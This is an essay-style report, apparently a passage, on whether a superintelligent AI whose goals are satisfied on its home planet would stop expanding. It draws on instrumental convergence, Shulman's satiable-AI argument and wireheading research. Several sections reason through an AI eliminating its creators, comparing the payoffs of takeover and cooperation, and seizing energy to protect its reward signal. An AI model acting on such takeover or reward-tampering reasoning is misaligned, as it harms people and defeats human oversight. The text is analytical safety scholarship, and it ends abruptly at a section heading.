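# Would a superintelligent AI that has satisfied its goals on its home planet stop expanding?

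## The scenario and what it assumes

A superintelligent AI is an artificial system that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning, engineering and strategy. A common prediction is that, once nobody could oppose it, such an AI would keep acquiring matter, energy and computing power, because more of these would help it achieve almost any goal. It would take its own planet first, then the neighbouring planets, then other stars. This prediction rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. But an AI might want something that a single planet can supply in full, and after getting it, the AI might have no use for the rest of the universe.

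### The original comment

The scenario comes from a discussion that began on the forum LessWrong in August 2013. The participants were arguing about the Fermi paradox (alien civilisations seem to have had the opportunity to arise, yet we see no sign of them) and about whether hostile alien AIs would have reached Earth by now. The person who started the discussion argued that any intelligence must arise from something like natural selection, as a useful trick for competing for resources, and could not imagine an intelligent life form that would not want to expand. One commenter replied with a counterexample.

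The commenter started from animals. A creature shaped by natural selection need not care about what selection rewards. Humans, for example, use birth control. A bird of prey or a big cat wants a territory of a certain size and does not try to enlarge it, because the territory already provides all it needs and policing a larger one would waste effort. The species may still spread as its numbers grow, even if no single animal wants more land.

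The commenter then applied this to a superintelligent AI that emerges in competition with other superintelligent AIs and with the species that created them. The AI spreads ruthlessly over its home planet to eliminate the competition. Once it has conquered the planet, it has everything it needs, or in the commenter's words, "its utility function is maximized". No competitors remain, so the AI "settles down, relaxes, and ceases expansion".

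The same comment includes a variant in which the AI does want to grow, in that it wants more computing power. If it learned to build a computer of unlimited capacity, perhaps by using a black hole, one such machine would meet all its needs. Further expansion would then have negative value, the commenter added, because communication over large distances is difficult. This variant depends on speculative physics, unlike the simpler version in which the planet is enough.

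When another participant objected, the commenter conceded that the scenario was "definitely unlikely" and explained that it was only an example, meant to answer the claim that every intelligent life form would want to expand. One coherent case is enough for that, however improbable. But forecasting what a real superintelligent AI would do also requires some idea of how often the case would arise.

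In this scenario, the AI defeats its creators first and stops expanding only after it has satisfied its goals. If it killed its creators in the process, stopping later would not help them, but it would benefit whoever lives on other planets or might one day live there.

### Utility functions, maximisers and satisficers

The scenario depends on what "its utility function is maximized" means. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The stock example is an AI that makes paperclips. In the simplest version, its utility is the number of paperclips that exist, so an outcome with two million paperclips has twice the utility of an outcome with one million.

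An agent can rarely be certain what its actions will cause, so it needs a way to compare actions with uncertain outcomes. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the AI's utility equals the number of clips made, and it can build one of two factories. A reliable factory will certainly make one million clips. An experimental factory has a 50% chance of making three million and a 50% chance of making none, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 3 million + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 million. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so if the AI is a maximiser, it builds the experimental factory.

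The AI's choice changes if its utility function counts clips only up to one million and everything else stays the same. This is a bounded utility function, one with a ceiling that no outcome exceeds. The reliable factory still scores one million, but the experimental factory scores only 0.5 × 1 million = 500,000, because two million of its three million clips no longer count. The AI is as much a maximiser as before, but it now builds the reliable factory.

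Unlike both, a satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. If the AI has the original utility function, which counts every clip, and a threshold of 800,000, both factories pass, with expected utilities of 1 million and 1.5 million. The rule does not pick between them. A satisficer may therefore settle for a modest plan or adopt an enormous one, since either can clear the threshold.

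People often treat bounded maximisers and satisficers as the same thing, an AI that is content with "enough". But a bounded maximiser values things only up to a limit, whereas a satisficer limits how hard it looks for something better. The commenter's scenario fits the bounded maximiser more closely, because the AI has got everything its utility function can give it, not just a result that will do.

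### Two meanings of "maximised"

"Satisfied its goals on its home planet" can mean that the AI's utility has reached its maximum, so that no outcome anywhere would score higher, or only that its utility is as high as one planet allows. For example, an AI that has turned all the metal on its planet into paperclips has done the best it can there, but if every paperclip adds to its utility, it would score higher with the metal of a second planet.

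Suppose that the home planet holds enough metal for one billion clips, and that other planets would supply enough for a trillion. Three utility functions then give the following results, where *n* is the number of clips. (The rows use different scales, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

| Utility function | One million clips | One billion clips (all the planet's metal) | One trillion clips (metal from elsewhere) |
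|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every clip: *n* | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Counts clips up to a million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Counts each clip for less than the last: *n* / (*n* + 1,000,000) | 0.5 | about 0.999 | about 0.999999 |

Only the AI that counts clips up to a million has nothing to gain elsewhere, because it reached the upper limit of its utility while most of the planet's metal was still in the ground. The third AI's utility function is also bounded, but each additional clip brings its utility slightly closer to 1 without ever reaching it. So the scenario requires an AI that can reach its upper limit with what the planet holds.

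An AI that still has something to gain elsewhere might stay home if the chance of success is too low to justify the journey. Suppose that the AI that counts every clip would use metal for a thousand clips to build a probe, which could reach a planet with metal for a billion. If the probe's chance of success is one in a million, the expected gain is a thousand clips, the same number the AI gives up by building it. The AI therefore launches only if the chance is higher than that. Better engineering would raise the chance and could end the AI's restraint.

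Once the AI reaches the ceiling, this calculation no longer applies, because a gain of zero isn't worth any sacrifice, whatever the odds. But the ceiling alone doesn't give the AI a reason to stay. If it could expand without any risk to its million clips, staying and leaving would have equal utility. The AI would prefer to stay only under a further assumption, such as that expansion would endanger the clips or that its utility function counts expansion itself as a loss.

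### What counts as stopping

"Ceases expansion" is clearer than "maximized", but people discussing the scenario easily shift from it to other claims. Expansion here means taking control of matter and energy beyond the home planet, either directly or through probes and successors, so an AI that mines its planet's moon has already expanded, though not far.

An AI can stop taking territory and still be active. The paperclip maker with its million clips might replace the rusted ones, guard the warehouse and watch the sky for asteroids without claiming anything beyond its planet. The commenter's scenario requires only that the AI stop expanding. The word "relaxes" perhaps suggests that it does nothing at all, which is a much stronger condition, but the argument doesn't depend on that. An AI that switched itself off after making its millionth clip could not respond if somebody later came to take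 the clips, so a maximiser whose goal includes preserving them would have reason to keep running.

Whether an AI is visible from afar is a separate question from whether it has stopped expanding. An AI confined to one planet might give off radio signals or waste heat that a distant astronomer could detect. An AI might also spread through many planetary systems and conceal itself, a possibility that another participant in the 2013 discussion raised. An empty-looking sky is therefore evidence about visible expansion, but only indirect evidence about whether any AI has stopped.

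In this report, a stop is "stable" if the AI never resumes expansion and leaves nothing behind that expands. This is a demanding standard because galaxies are billions of years old, and even a million-year pause is short on that scale. Crossing a galaxy can also be quick by comparison. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds, and a wave of such probes moving at 1% of the speed of light would cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in about ten million years, not counting stops.

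### The conditions

The AI will stop expanding permanently only if four conditions all hold: its goal is local and can be fully satisfied, it has no instrumental reason to go further, it does not later change its mind, and it leaves no successor that expands.

A satiable goal is one that an agent can fully achieve with limited resources, and a local goal concerns only what happens in one place, here the home planet. A goal can have one property without the other. "Put a paperclip on every planet in the galaxy" is satiable, but the AI must travel to achieve it. "Make as many paperclips as possible on the home planet" is local, but the AI could keep importing metal from asteroids and other planets as long as it had room for the clips. The scenario needs a goal like "Have a million paperclips on the home planet", which is both satiable and local and can be achieved with the planet's own resources.

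Even with such a goal, the AI could have an instrumental reason to expand, meaning that expansion would help it achieve something else. It might want distant outposts to protect its clips. Or, as the main reply in the 2013 discussion said, it might want control of the rest of the universe in case it has misjudged what it values or how best to act at home. The AI in the scenario already conquers its planet for an instrumental reason, to eliminate competition, and nothing in the comment suggests that it valued the conquest for its own sake. The commenter has to assume that this reason does not apply beyond the planet. That is plausible if every possible competitor lives there, but less so if the AI thinks that others could arrive from elsewhere.

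The requirement that the AI never change its mind rules out two kinds of change. The AI's goal might change through damage, error or deliberate self-modification. Or the goal might stay fixed while the AI's beliefs change, so that expansion now looks useful where it had looked pointless. There is a case that goals, at least, could be made permanent. *AGI and Lock-In*, a report on the website of the research organisation Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will make it technologically feasible to build long-lived institutions around a wide variety of goals. According to the report, such institutions could preserve detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing information. With enough investment, they could very probably pursue those values faithfully until something external stopped them or the values implied that they should stop.

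A satisfied AI that stops acquiring territory would be an example of values with a stopping point. But the claim that an AI's values could be made permanent is about what someone could build with enough effort, and an AI that came to power by fighting its rivals may not have made that effort. The claim also applies to any goal, so it supports the permanence of an expansionist AI as much as that of a contented one. And an AI that keeps its values intact will still act differently when it learns something new, so it could start expanding again even if its values were permanent.

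Even a small chance of resuming expansion adds up over these periods. Suppose, for illustration, that in each thousand years the AI has a one in a thousand chance of starting to expand again, independently of what happened before. The probability that it has not resumed after a million years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. After ten million years, it is less than one in twenty thousand. A stop is likely to last billions of years only if the chance of resuming falls almost to zero and then stays there or keeps falling.

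The last condition, that no successor expands, is easy to overlook because an AI may stop while its machines keep expanding. In the comments on *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, a later LessWrong post, the user turchin granted that an AI might halt for many reasons, but argued that before it broke down it could have built self-replicating probes that do not evolve. In turchin's view, the crisis that halted the AI would not affect the probes, which would go on consuming the universe. Turchin also thought that if many AIs had failed in this way before us, at least one would surely have launched such probes. Another user, Raiden, replied that the AIs might never create them, since most utility functions do not require them.

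Turchin's argument concerns an AI that breaks down, possibly before meeting its goals, so it is weaker against an AI that stops because it has finished. A paperclip maker that needs one million clips and can make them on its home planet has no obvious use for probes, and in that case Raiden's reply seems right. But during the war that comes before, an AI that is not yet sure of beating its rivals has a good reason to send copies of itself out of their reach in case it loses. If it then wins, the copies are already on their way to another star. A radio signal travels faster than any probe and could in principle recall them, provided that the AI built the probes to obey such a signal and that they can tell the order from an enemy's forgery. The AI's rivals would have had the same reason to send out copies, and those would not obey the winner's recall signal.

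## The case that the AI would stop

### The predator and its territory

The 2013 comment compared the AI to a bird of prey that defends a territory and never tries to enlarge it. Suppose a hawk needs ten square kilometres to feed itself. If it has only five, it goes hungry and has good reason to fight a neighbour for more. Expanding from ten to twenty would leave it worse off, even if it could win every fight, because it would eat no better and would have a longer border to patrol and more intruders to chase away.

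An AI at its ceiling is indifferent to expansion, but the effort of policing gives the hawk a reason to stay put. The difficulty of communicating over large distances, which the commenter mentioned, might give the AI a similar reason. Another participant in the discussion suggested that an AI and a colony more than about ten light-years away could not exchange messages quickly or keep their views aligned, so founding the colony would turn one AI into two and raise the odds of conflict. An AI that has just fought a war to be alone on its planet might not want to create a new rival.

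The hawk analogy can't show that the AI's appetite would have a limit. A hawk's body limits its appetite, but only the utility function limits an AI's. The prey in a hawk's territory also reproduce every year, while an AI that keeps replacing rusted paperclips uses up ore that doesn't renew itself, although recycling would make it last longer. Hawks as a species do spread, so the AI resembles a single hawk only if it makes no copies or successors with needs of their own.

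The commenter's other example, birth control, doesn't depend on a territory. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left many descendants, partly by giving them a desire for sex, and people with contraceptives can satisfy that desire without having children. Likewise, a ruthless competition could produce an AI with desires that helped it win and that it can now satisfy at home, so an AI shaped by competition wouldn't necessarily expand. The example doesn't show how often such an AI would stay home, since humans use birth control and have still settled almost every part of their planet.

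### Goals that allow a stop

An AI's utility function can limit its goals to a certain amount, place, or period. It can also include a preference for leaving everything else alone.

Suppose the AI has a goal that is limited in amount, such as knowing the first trillion digits of pi and keeping them in a vault on its planet. Once the vault holds the digits, more metal or energy can't add any that the AI wants. But if the goal were worded so that the digits had to be as secure as possible, the AI's demand for security would have no limit, even though it would need no more digits.

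A goal that concerns one place stops the AI from expanding only if the place fills up before local supplies run out. An AI that wants as many trees as possible on one island sets no limit on their number, but once trees cover the island, soil from another planet won't make room for more. The AI that imports metal to make more clips at home can keep importing it until it runs out of room.

A deadline on the AI's goal would limit how far it has reason to expand. For example, if the AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible within ten years and its probes travel at 10% of the speed of light, they can cover only one light-year in that time. The star nearest to the Sun is more than four light-years away, so an AI starting from Earth would have no reason to send probes to other stars, though it would still have reason to mine the Sun's planets. With a deadline a million years away, its probes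 could cross the galaxy. Once the deadline passes, nothing the AI does affects its utility, so it has no reason either to keep expanding or to recall the machines it has already sent out.

One participant in the 2013 discussion also suggested that a utility function might include "preservation in an untouched state", much as humans declare a piece of nature a protected wilderness, or a wish to observe how things develop without influencing them. Such an AI might tend a garden at home and count any disturbance beyond its atmosphere as a loss. That gives it a positive reason to stay, which a limit on amount, place or time doesn't. The AI stays at home if it only wants to avoid disturbing other planets itself, but it might station a guard at every star if it wants nobody else to disturb them either.

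An AI could also have a mixed goal. Suppose its utility is the number of its clips, up to a million, minus ten for every tonne of matter it moves off its planet. Launching a 1,000-tonne spacecraft to deflect an asteroid would reduce its utility by 10,000, or 1% of the utility of a million clips. If the spacecraft was sure to work, the AI would launch it only if the asteroid had more than a 1% chance of destroying all the clips. Such an AI would leave its planet only in an emergency. All these goals are easy to write down, but that doesn't show how often a real AI would have one.

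### What a satiable AI gains from aggression

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. The drive to acquire resources matters most here. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argued that such drives are less threatening in AIs that might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of it than in very powerful AIs. A weaker AI has less motive to start a conflict because it is less likely to win.

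Shulman's argument turns on a comparison between the expected utility of cooperating and that of attacking, which might end in victory or defeat. If *p* is the chance of victory, a maximiser attacks only if

*p* × (utility of victory) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of defeat) > expected utility of cooperation.

Suppose that humans offer an AI enough metal for a million paperclips in return for its work. There is a 99% chance that they keep their promise, and if they break it the AI gets nothing. The AI could instead try to seize the planet, which holds metal for a billion clips. It has a 90% chance of success, and if it fails, the humans destroy it and it gets nothing. An AI that counts clips only up to a million and an AI that counts every clip then face very different choices:

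| AI's utility function | Cooperation | Attempted takeover | Chance of victory needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts clips up to a million | 990,000 | 900,000 | more than 99% |
| Counts every clip | 990,000 | 900,000,000 | more than about 0.1% |

The satiable AI cooperates because winning would bring it 999 million clips that don't count toward its goal, while losing a fight would mean losing everything. The insatiable AI attacks, and would do so even with a one in five hundred chance of winning.

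Shulman therefore suggested that, if nobody can build reliably safe AI, developers could build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and humans could credibly commit to making cooperation almost as good for an AI as successful aggression. In the example, the humans can secure the satiable AI's cooperation by promising it a thousandth of the planet's metal. At the same 99% odds, they would have to promise the insatiable AI about 91%, since that gives it roughly the 90% it expects from an attack.

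The superintelligent AI in the scenario is a harder case than the AIs Shulman had in mind. If the satiable AI has a 99.9% chance of victory, it attacks too, because fighting is safer than trusting a promise that holds 99% of the time. It doesn't want the rest of the planet, but it wants to be rid of anyone who might take its million clips or switch it off. The humans could prevent the attack by making their promise more than 99.9% reliable, but that would be difficult.

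This also suggests that a satiable AI might well have eliminated its rivals, as the 2013 comment supposes, because they threatened its clips. If it had a 60% chance of keeping its clips while insatiable rivals shared the planet, and an 80% chance of defeating them all, it would fight. After winning, it would have no reason to keep fighting, so a maximiser could consistently wage a ruthless war and then stop completely.

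A satiable AI would often have better options than war, though. Ten AIs that each need a thousandth of the planet's metal could share it and leave 99% unused. An insatiable AI would be willing to fight at far worse odds, so an AI that conquers the planet is more likely to be insatiable than one picked at random. If half of the AIs on a planet are satiable, one in ten of the satiable AIs and nine in ten of the insatiable ones choose to fight, and every fighter has the same chance of winning, then the conqueror will be satiable one time in ten. Shulman's argument makes it more plausible that a satiable AI would live peacefully among others, and less plausible that it would end up alone. A peaceful AI might never expand, but it would not be able to stop its neighbours from expanding.

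### Diminishing returns

An AI might also stop without reaching any ceiling, if each additional planet were worth so much less than the last that the AI didn't bother to take it. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) uses this idea to explain why we see no alien civilisations.

Vallstrom needs a stricter definition of diminishing returns than the one economists often use, which is that each additional unit of a resource brings less benefit than the one before. Under that definition, the benefit of each unit could shrink so slowly that a graph of the total benefit would look like a straight line. Vallstrom requires the total benefit to eventually grow more slowly than every root of the resources, including the square root, the cube root and the hundredth root. In symbols, *f* has diminishing returns if, for every positive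 whole number *n*, *f*(*x*) eventually stays below some constant multiple of *x*^(1/*n*). The square root grows too fast to qualify, since a hundred times the resources would still bring ten times the benefit. The logarithm qualifies because it grows much more slowly. If benefit is the base-10 logarithm of resources, a hundred times the resources adds only 2 to the benefit, whatever the starting point.

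Vallstrom cites research finding that well-being and life satisfaction rise roughly with the logarithm of income, and that wealthy nations are often past the point at which using more resources adds much to well-being. Vallstrom sees the same pattern in assigning more agents to a task to make success more certain. If each agent succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.9, one agent gives a 90% chance, two give 99% and three give 99.9%. The third agent adds 0.9 percentage points, and all further agents together could add at most 0.1.

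The other half of Vallstrom's argument is that evolution often favours cooperation, and Vallstrom expects it to do so among AIs that reproduce, vary and compete. When extra resources bring little benefit, an AI loses little by leaving them to others, so cooperation becomes easier as wealth increases. A rich and cooperative AI would then need a good reason to do something as disruptive as harnessing the energy of an entire galaxy. Vallstrom accepts that this could be done quickly, in about half a million years for probes that start near the galaxy's centre and travel at 10% of the speed of light. Vallstrom concludes only that there may, on the whole, be no incentive to do it.

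For a maximiser, however, logarithmic returns are not enough reason to stop. Suppose that an AI's utility is the logarithm of its resources, that it owns everything around one star, and that a probe uses a millionth of its resources. A successful probe would double those resources by giving it a second, similar star. Sending the probe is worthwhile if the chance of success exceeds about 1.4 in a million. If the AI's utility were proportional to its resources, the threshold would be one in a million, so the logarithm hardly changes the decision. When the AI owns a million stars, one more adds very little utility, but a probe also uses a far smaller share of its resources, so the threshold stays close to one in a million.

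Most of the restraint in Vallstrom's account must therefore come from cooperation, which fits the 2013 scenario badly. An AI that has eliminated its creators and every competing AI has nobody left on its planet to cooperate with. Unless it expects to meet others in space, it faces no social pressure to hold back. The findings about income are also weak evidence about an AI that makes paperclips, because they concern human well-being, and the billionth clip may count as much to the AI as the first.

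### Whether a ruthless AI could be unexpansive

The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio reach a similar conclusion from the opposite premise, that natural selection will not shape advanced AI. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they propose that biological intelligence is a brief phase before machines take over, so most alien intelligence would be electronic. Natural selection favored aggression and expansion in living things, but the machines would develop by other means, and their evolution "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". The machines might last a billion years, perhaps leading "quiet, contemplative lives".

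The argument shows that a quiet machine is possible, but not that it is likely. Rees and Livio also say that humans will not be able to understand the machines' motives, which leaves little basis for expecting the machines to be contemplative. They add that the machines will leave their makers' planet and may prefer zero gravity, especially for building massive structures. An AI that moves to a station in deep space and builds something massive there has expanded in the sense that matters here, even if it never goes any further.

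In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the Earth scientist Craig Walton concludes that an AI determined not to evolve would have to give up expansion entirely. He argues that natural selection can affect AI because AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution, which are variation, inheritance and some non-random selection among the variants. Developers produce new versions and keep the ones that work. An AI that spread across a galaxy would find evolution hard to avoid, because its parts would need years or millennia to exchange information and each would have to adapt to local materials and energy. The parts would therefore drift apart and begin to compete.

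That conclusion can also be an argument for stopping. An AI that cares about its present goals has reason to prevent distant descendants with other goals from appearing, and staying at home is one way to do that. Natural selection also would not act on a single AI on a single planet, because there would be no copies that vary and compete.

Walton also finds it unlikely that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would be completely unexpansive afterwards. This objection applies to the 2013 comment, in which the AI crushes all opposition and then relaxes. It does not apply to Rees and Livio's case as stated, because they describe machines that overtake humans but do not say that the machines kill anyone.

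The strength of the objection depends on why the AI killed its creators. If it wanted the matter and energy they were using, it would probably want the next planet's too. If it killed them because they could switch it off, as the satiable AI in the example above did, their deaths removed the reason for its aggression. But an AI that kills people because they might someday threaten it may see a similar threat in a civilisation around another star. A fearful AI would stay at home only if it thought that no such civilisation existed or that its planet was the safest place from which to face one.

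If an AI kills its creators, that is therefore evidence, but not proof, that it will expand. Insatiable AIs have more to gain from killing their creators, as in the takeover example, so an AI that has done so is more likely to be insatiable. Walton's claim is about likelihood, and as such it holds up well. The commenter, who also thought the scenario unlikely, could accept it.

One reader asked Walton whether evolution favours expansion into space, since evolved creatures repeat behaviour that was adaptive in the past, and flying to the stars has never been adaptive. Walton replied that whatever evolves must replicate and therefore expand by definition, and that intelligence has now made space travel possible. But replication does not require expansion, since a population that only replaces its dead can replicate forever without growing.

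### Control of the reward signal

An AI might care about the number that measures its success rather than about things in the world, such as paperclips. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, a system receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that get it more. A system that gained control of this number could set it to its maximum, which researchers call wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of pursuing the objective the reward is supposed to encourage.

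In a demonstration program called *AIXIjs* (2017), an agent moves around a grid and collects rewards. One tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later observation carries the largest reward the program can represent, about 10^16. No other reward on the grid is nearly as large, so an agent that maximises reward should go to that tile. An AI that had set its reward to the highest possible value could not gain any more reward by expanding to another planet, and it would need very little hardware to store one number.

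An AI whose goal is to have paperclips would not take this route, because it would judge the plan by how many clips would exist afterwards, and a false reading on a counter doesn't make any. Omohundro argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their measurements of utility from corruption for this sort of reason. An AI would count controlling the signal as success only if it valued the signal itself.

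Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when a small learning system can satisfy itself directly. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They received a reward for finishing and another, capped at 0.75 per attempt, for relieving three artificial "needs" that built up over time. Some agents could also reset all three needs with a single action. Agents learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

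The agents kept choosing their actions almost at random, so they had neither learned the task nor settled into rest. Their behaviour therefore doesn't suggest that a satisfied AI loses interest in everything else. Metoyer also calculated that the best plan was to use the reset once or twice and still finish the task, because the reset could not supply the reward for finishing. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored performance on the task in every run. The result reflects a failure of learning in small networks, and a superintelligent AI would presumably not make the same mistake. An AI that controlled its entire reward would differ from these agents because it would have no reward outside its control left to work for.

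An AI that wants only to compute might also stop if it had the computer of unlimited capacity described in the 2013 comment, but no known technology provides such a machine. If its computer were enormous but finite, the AI could still do more with more hardware, although distance would reduce the benefit. A message to a computer around the nearest star would take more than four years each way, so work that required constant exchange between the two computers would run faster at home. The AI could get around this delay by splitting its work into independent parts or by bringing the material back to its planet.

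Even an AI with full control of its reward has to keep that control. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent may come to treat the reward itself as its goal, because no observation can prove that the reward stands for anything else. Cohen and Hutter illustrate this in The Decoder with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward. To find out whether its reward depends on what the box displays or what the camera sees, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the paper, so from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

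The agent can now show the camera a 1, the highest possible number, but the authors don't expect it to stop there. Asteroids, cosmic rays or humans might damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce that risk a little. They conclude that the agent would want all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera, leaving none for humans. This conclusion assumes that an agent can gain that much power and that advanced agents would defeat humans in a direct contest. The 2013 scenario is based on the same two assumptions.

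The ceiling doesn't protect against this, because it limits the reward at each moment and not the total over time. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 every year until something destroys the camera, and the risk of this is one in ten thousand per year. The agent can expect about 10,000 years of reward. Halving the risk raises this to 20,000 years, and halving it again raises it to 40,000. As long as the agent can keep reducing the risk, it can keep increasing its expected total.

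The motive would be much weaker in an agent that cared less about the distant future. If each year counted 1% less than the year before, even an eternity of maximum reward would be worth only 100 times the first year's reward. With the same risk of one in ten thousand, the agent could already expect about 99% of that total, so perfect safety would add only 1%. The agent would still have reason to pursue that 1% if it gave up nothing by doing so. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss this kind of short-sightedness as one possible way to avoid the problem, though they have concerns about all the ways they discuss.

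Their essay concerns energy on Earth, but the same reasoning applies in space. An agent that fears asteroids has reason to build telescopes and interceptors there, and energy from beyond the planet would strengthen the camera's defenses just as energy from Earth would. But expansion can also endanger the camera. A colony that drifted away from the agent's goals might return as an enemy, so the agent would have to weigh the protection each new outpost offered against the risk of losing control of it.

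## The case that it would keep expanding

### Omohundro's chess robot

The usual reason for expecting an AI to expand is that resources help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrated this with a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It needs computers to run its search and would benefit from money for books and tutors, so it has reason to break into other machines and rob banks, although neither is part of its goal. Most resources are in outer space, so an AI that wants resources also has reason to explore it, and to arrive first, because it can then use what it finds for longer and keep others from taking it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter.

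The robot is a poor guide to a satisfied AI, because the goal of winning "as many games as possible" can never be fully met. If its goal were to win only a thousand games, it would have no use for another tutor after the thousandth win. Omohundro also expected AIs to get more out of the resources they already have, since an improvement in efficiency takes effort once and its benefits last as long as the system runs. The robot with the open-ended goal would still have reason to expand, because however efficient it is, it can win more games with two planets than with one. But efficiency might make one planet more than enough for a robot that needs only a thousand wins.

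### Bostrom's argument

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized these drives into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents, though not necessarily all, are likely to pursue them. The goals he discussed were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

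Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file them. An AI's urge to expand might fade after its victory, but an AI with an instrumental reason to expand would still have that reason for as long as it calculated that expanding served its goals.

Bostrom considered an AI much like the one in the 2013 comment. He called it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence without competitors would want only modest resources, perhaps enough to run its mind and some virtual reality. That supposition is based on people, who accumulate wealth largely for social reasons such as status. With mature technology, an AI could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup systems and new lives, real or simulated. Such projects could easily use up more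 than one planet.

An AI would also have to give up far less to acquire resources once it could build self-replicating probes. One successful launch could eventually give it a large part of the observable universe, provided that nobody lives there. Suppose the first probe uses the metal of 1,000 paperclips and the number of probes keeps doubling. After 37 doublings there are more than 100 billion, enough for every star in a large galaxy, and the metal in the first probe comes to less than a hundred-millionth of a paperclip per star. Expansion could therefore be worthwhile even if the AI valued each star very little.

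Bostrom then applied this to an agent that cares only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet. It could still use the rest of the cosmos to compute better ways of using that volume, and to defend it. Since new resources would keep getting easier to acquire, he thought the agent might go on acquiring them indefinitely, even if the returns fell steeply. The AI's territory would grow as a rough sphere around the home planet until the expansion of the universe carried everything else out of reach.

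A satisfied AI gives up even less by building a probe. If it wants a million clips and owns enough metal for a billion, it can build the probe from metal it has no other use for, so the only drawbacks that matter to it are those that put the million clips at risk.

Impatience doesn't necessarily set a limit either. Suppose that an AI values each year 1% less than the year before, and that a probe uses one unit of resources and returns five a century later. At launch, those five units are worth about 1.8 to the AI, so it sends the probe. If it considers the same launch a thousand years ahead, both amounts shrink to about 1/23,000 of their value, so the launch is still worthwhile. Bostrom concluded that discounting of this kind would not make an agent stop after a while. But his argument holds only if the delay between spending and return stays roughly constant. An AI with a local goal benefits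 from a distant star only through what comes back, and the wait grows with the distance. The AI in the example would ignore any star from which the five units took more than about 160 years to arrive.

Bostrom attached several qualifications. An agent without cheap spaceflight, or without the technology to turn raw matter into something useful, may find that expansion costs too much. A late starter may find that others have already claimed everything within reach. If the AI isn't sure that it is the only superintelligence, strategic considerations come in that Bostrom thought nobody yet fully understood. He also listed reasons why a superintelligence with no rivals might decline to develop a technology:

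- it foresees no use for the technology
- the development would cost too much for what it brings
- one of its final values requires it to abstain
- the technology might threaten its internal stability
- it has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology.

Each of these could be a reason not to build probes. The 2013 comment relies on the AI having no use for them, which Bostrom's passage about the home planet disputes. He may be right that the AI would want more computing power, but he also warned that a superintelligence might get what it wants in ways that humans do not foresee, perhaps through undiscovered physics. The black-hole computer in the 2013 comment would be an example, and it would make most of the expansion unnecessary.

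### More computing power for the home planet

In the main reply to the 2013 comment, the writer went further than Bostrom and denied that the AI could stop at all: "Far too many things have to align for this to happen." The writer did not separate three arguments that depend on different assumptions: distant matter could supply computing power, the AI might be wrong about what it values, and a discovery in physics might make the rest of the universe important.

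The argument about computing power is the same as Bostrom's, and its strength depends on how much the AI still has to work out. Bostrom explains that formal models measure the value of information by how much better an agent can expect to do if it decides with the information than without it, so information that will never change a decision is worth nothing. The same test applies to computation. An AI that has its million paperclips must still replace the rusted ones and keep the warehouse dry, but a small computer can plan that.

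An AI has a harder problem if its goal is for an island to hold as much living wood as possible. With 100 planting sites and ten species to choose from for each, there are 10^100 possible plans, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could check them one by one. Unless the AI can prove that its plan is the best, it can't rule out that more hardware would find a better one.

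The improvement might be tiny, though. Suppose each further season of planning takes ten times as much computing. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 0.000000045%, so an AI that captured all the Sun's light would have roughly two billion times as much as falls on Earth. It could then plan about nine seasons further ahead. Another 100 billion stars like the Sun would add eleven more. An AI that already planned a thousand seasons ahead would gain very little from an entire galaxy.

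Distance reduces the gain further. An answer from a computer 1,000 light-years away arrives at least 2,000 years after the question is sent, too late to help decide what to plant this spring. Many forecasts also depend more on measurements of the island's soil and weather than on computing, and a computer near another star can't take those measurements.

Bostrom himself mentions an animal for which more thinking isn't worthwhile. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An AI with only a warehouse to look after is in a similar position, except that a brain uses up the sea squirt's food, while spare computers use up nothing the AI cares about. The argument is therefore a serious one for an AI with a local but open-ended goal. For an AI whose goal is already met as fully as possible, it shows only that more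 computing would probably do no harm.

### Doubt about its own values

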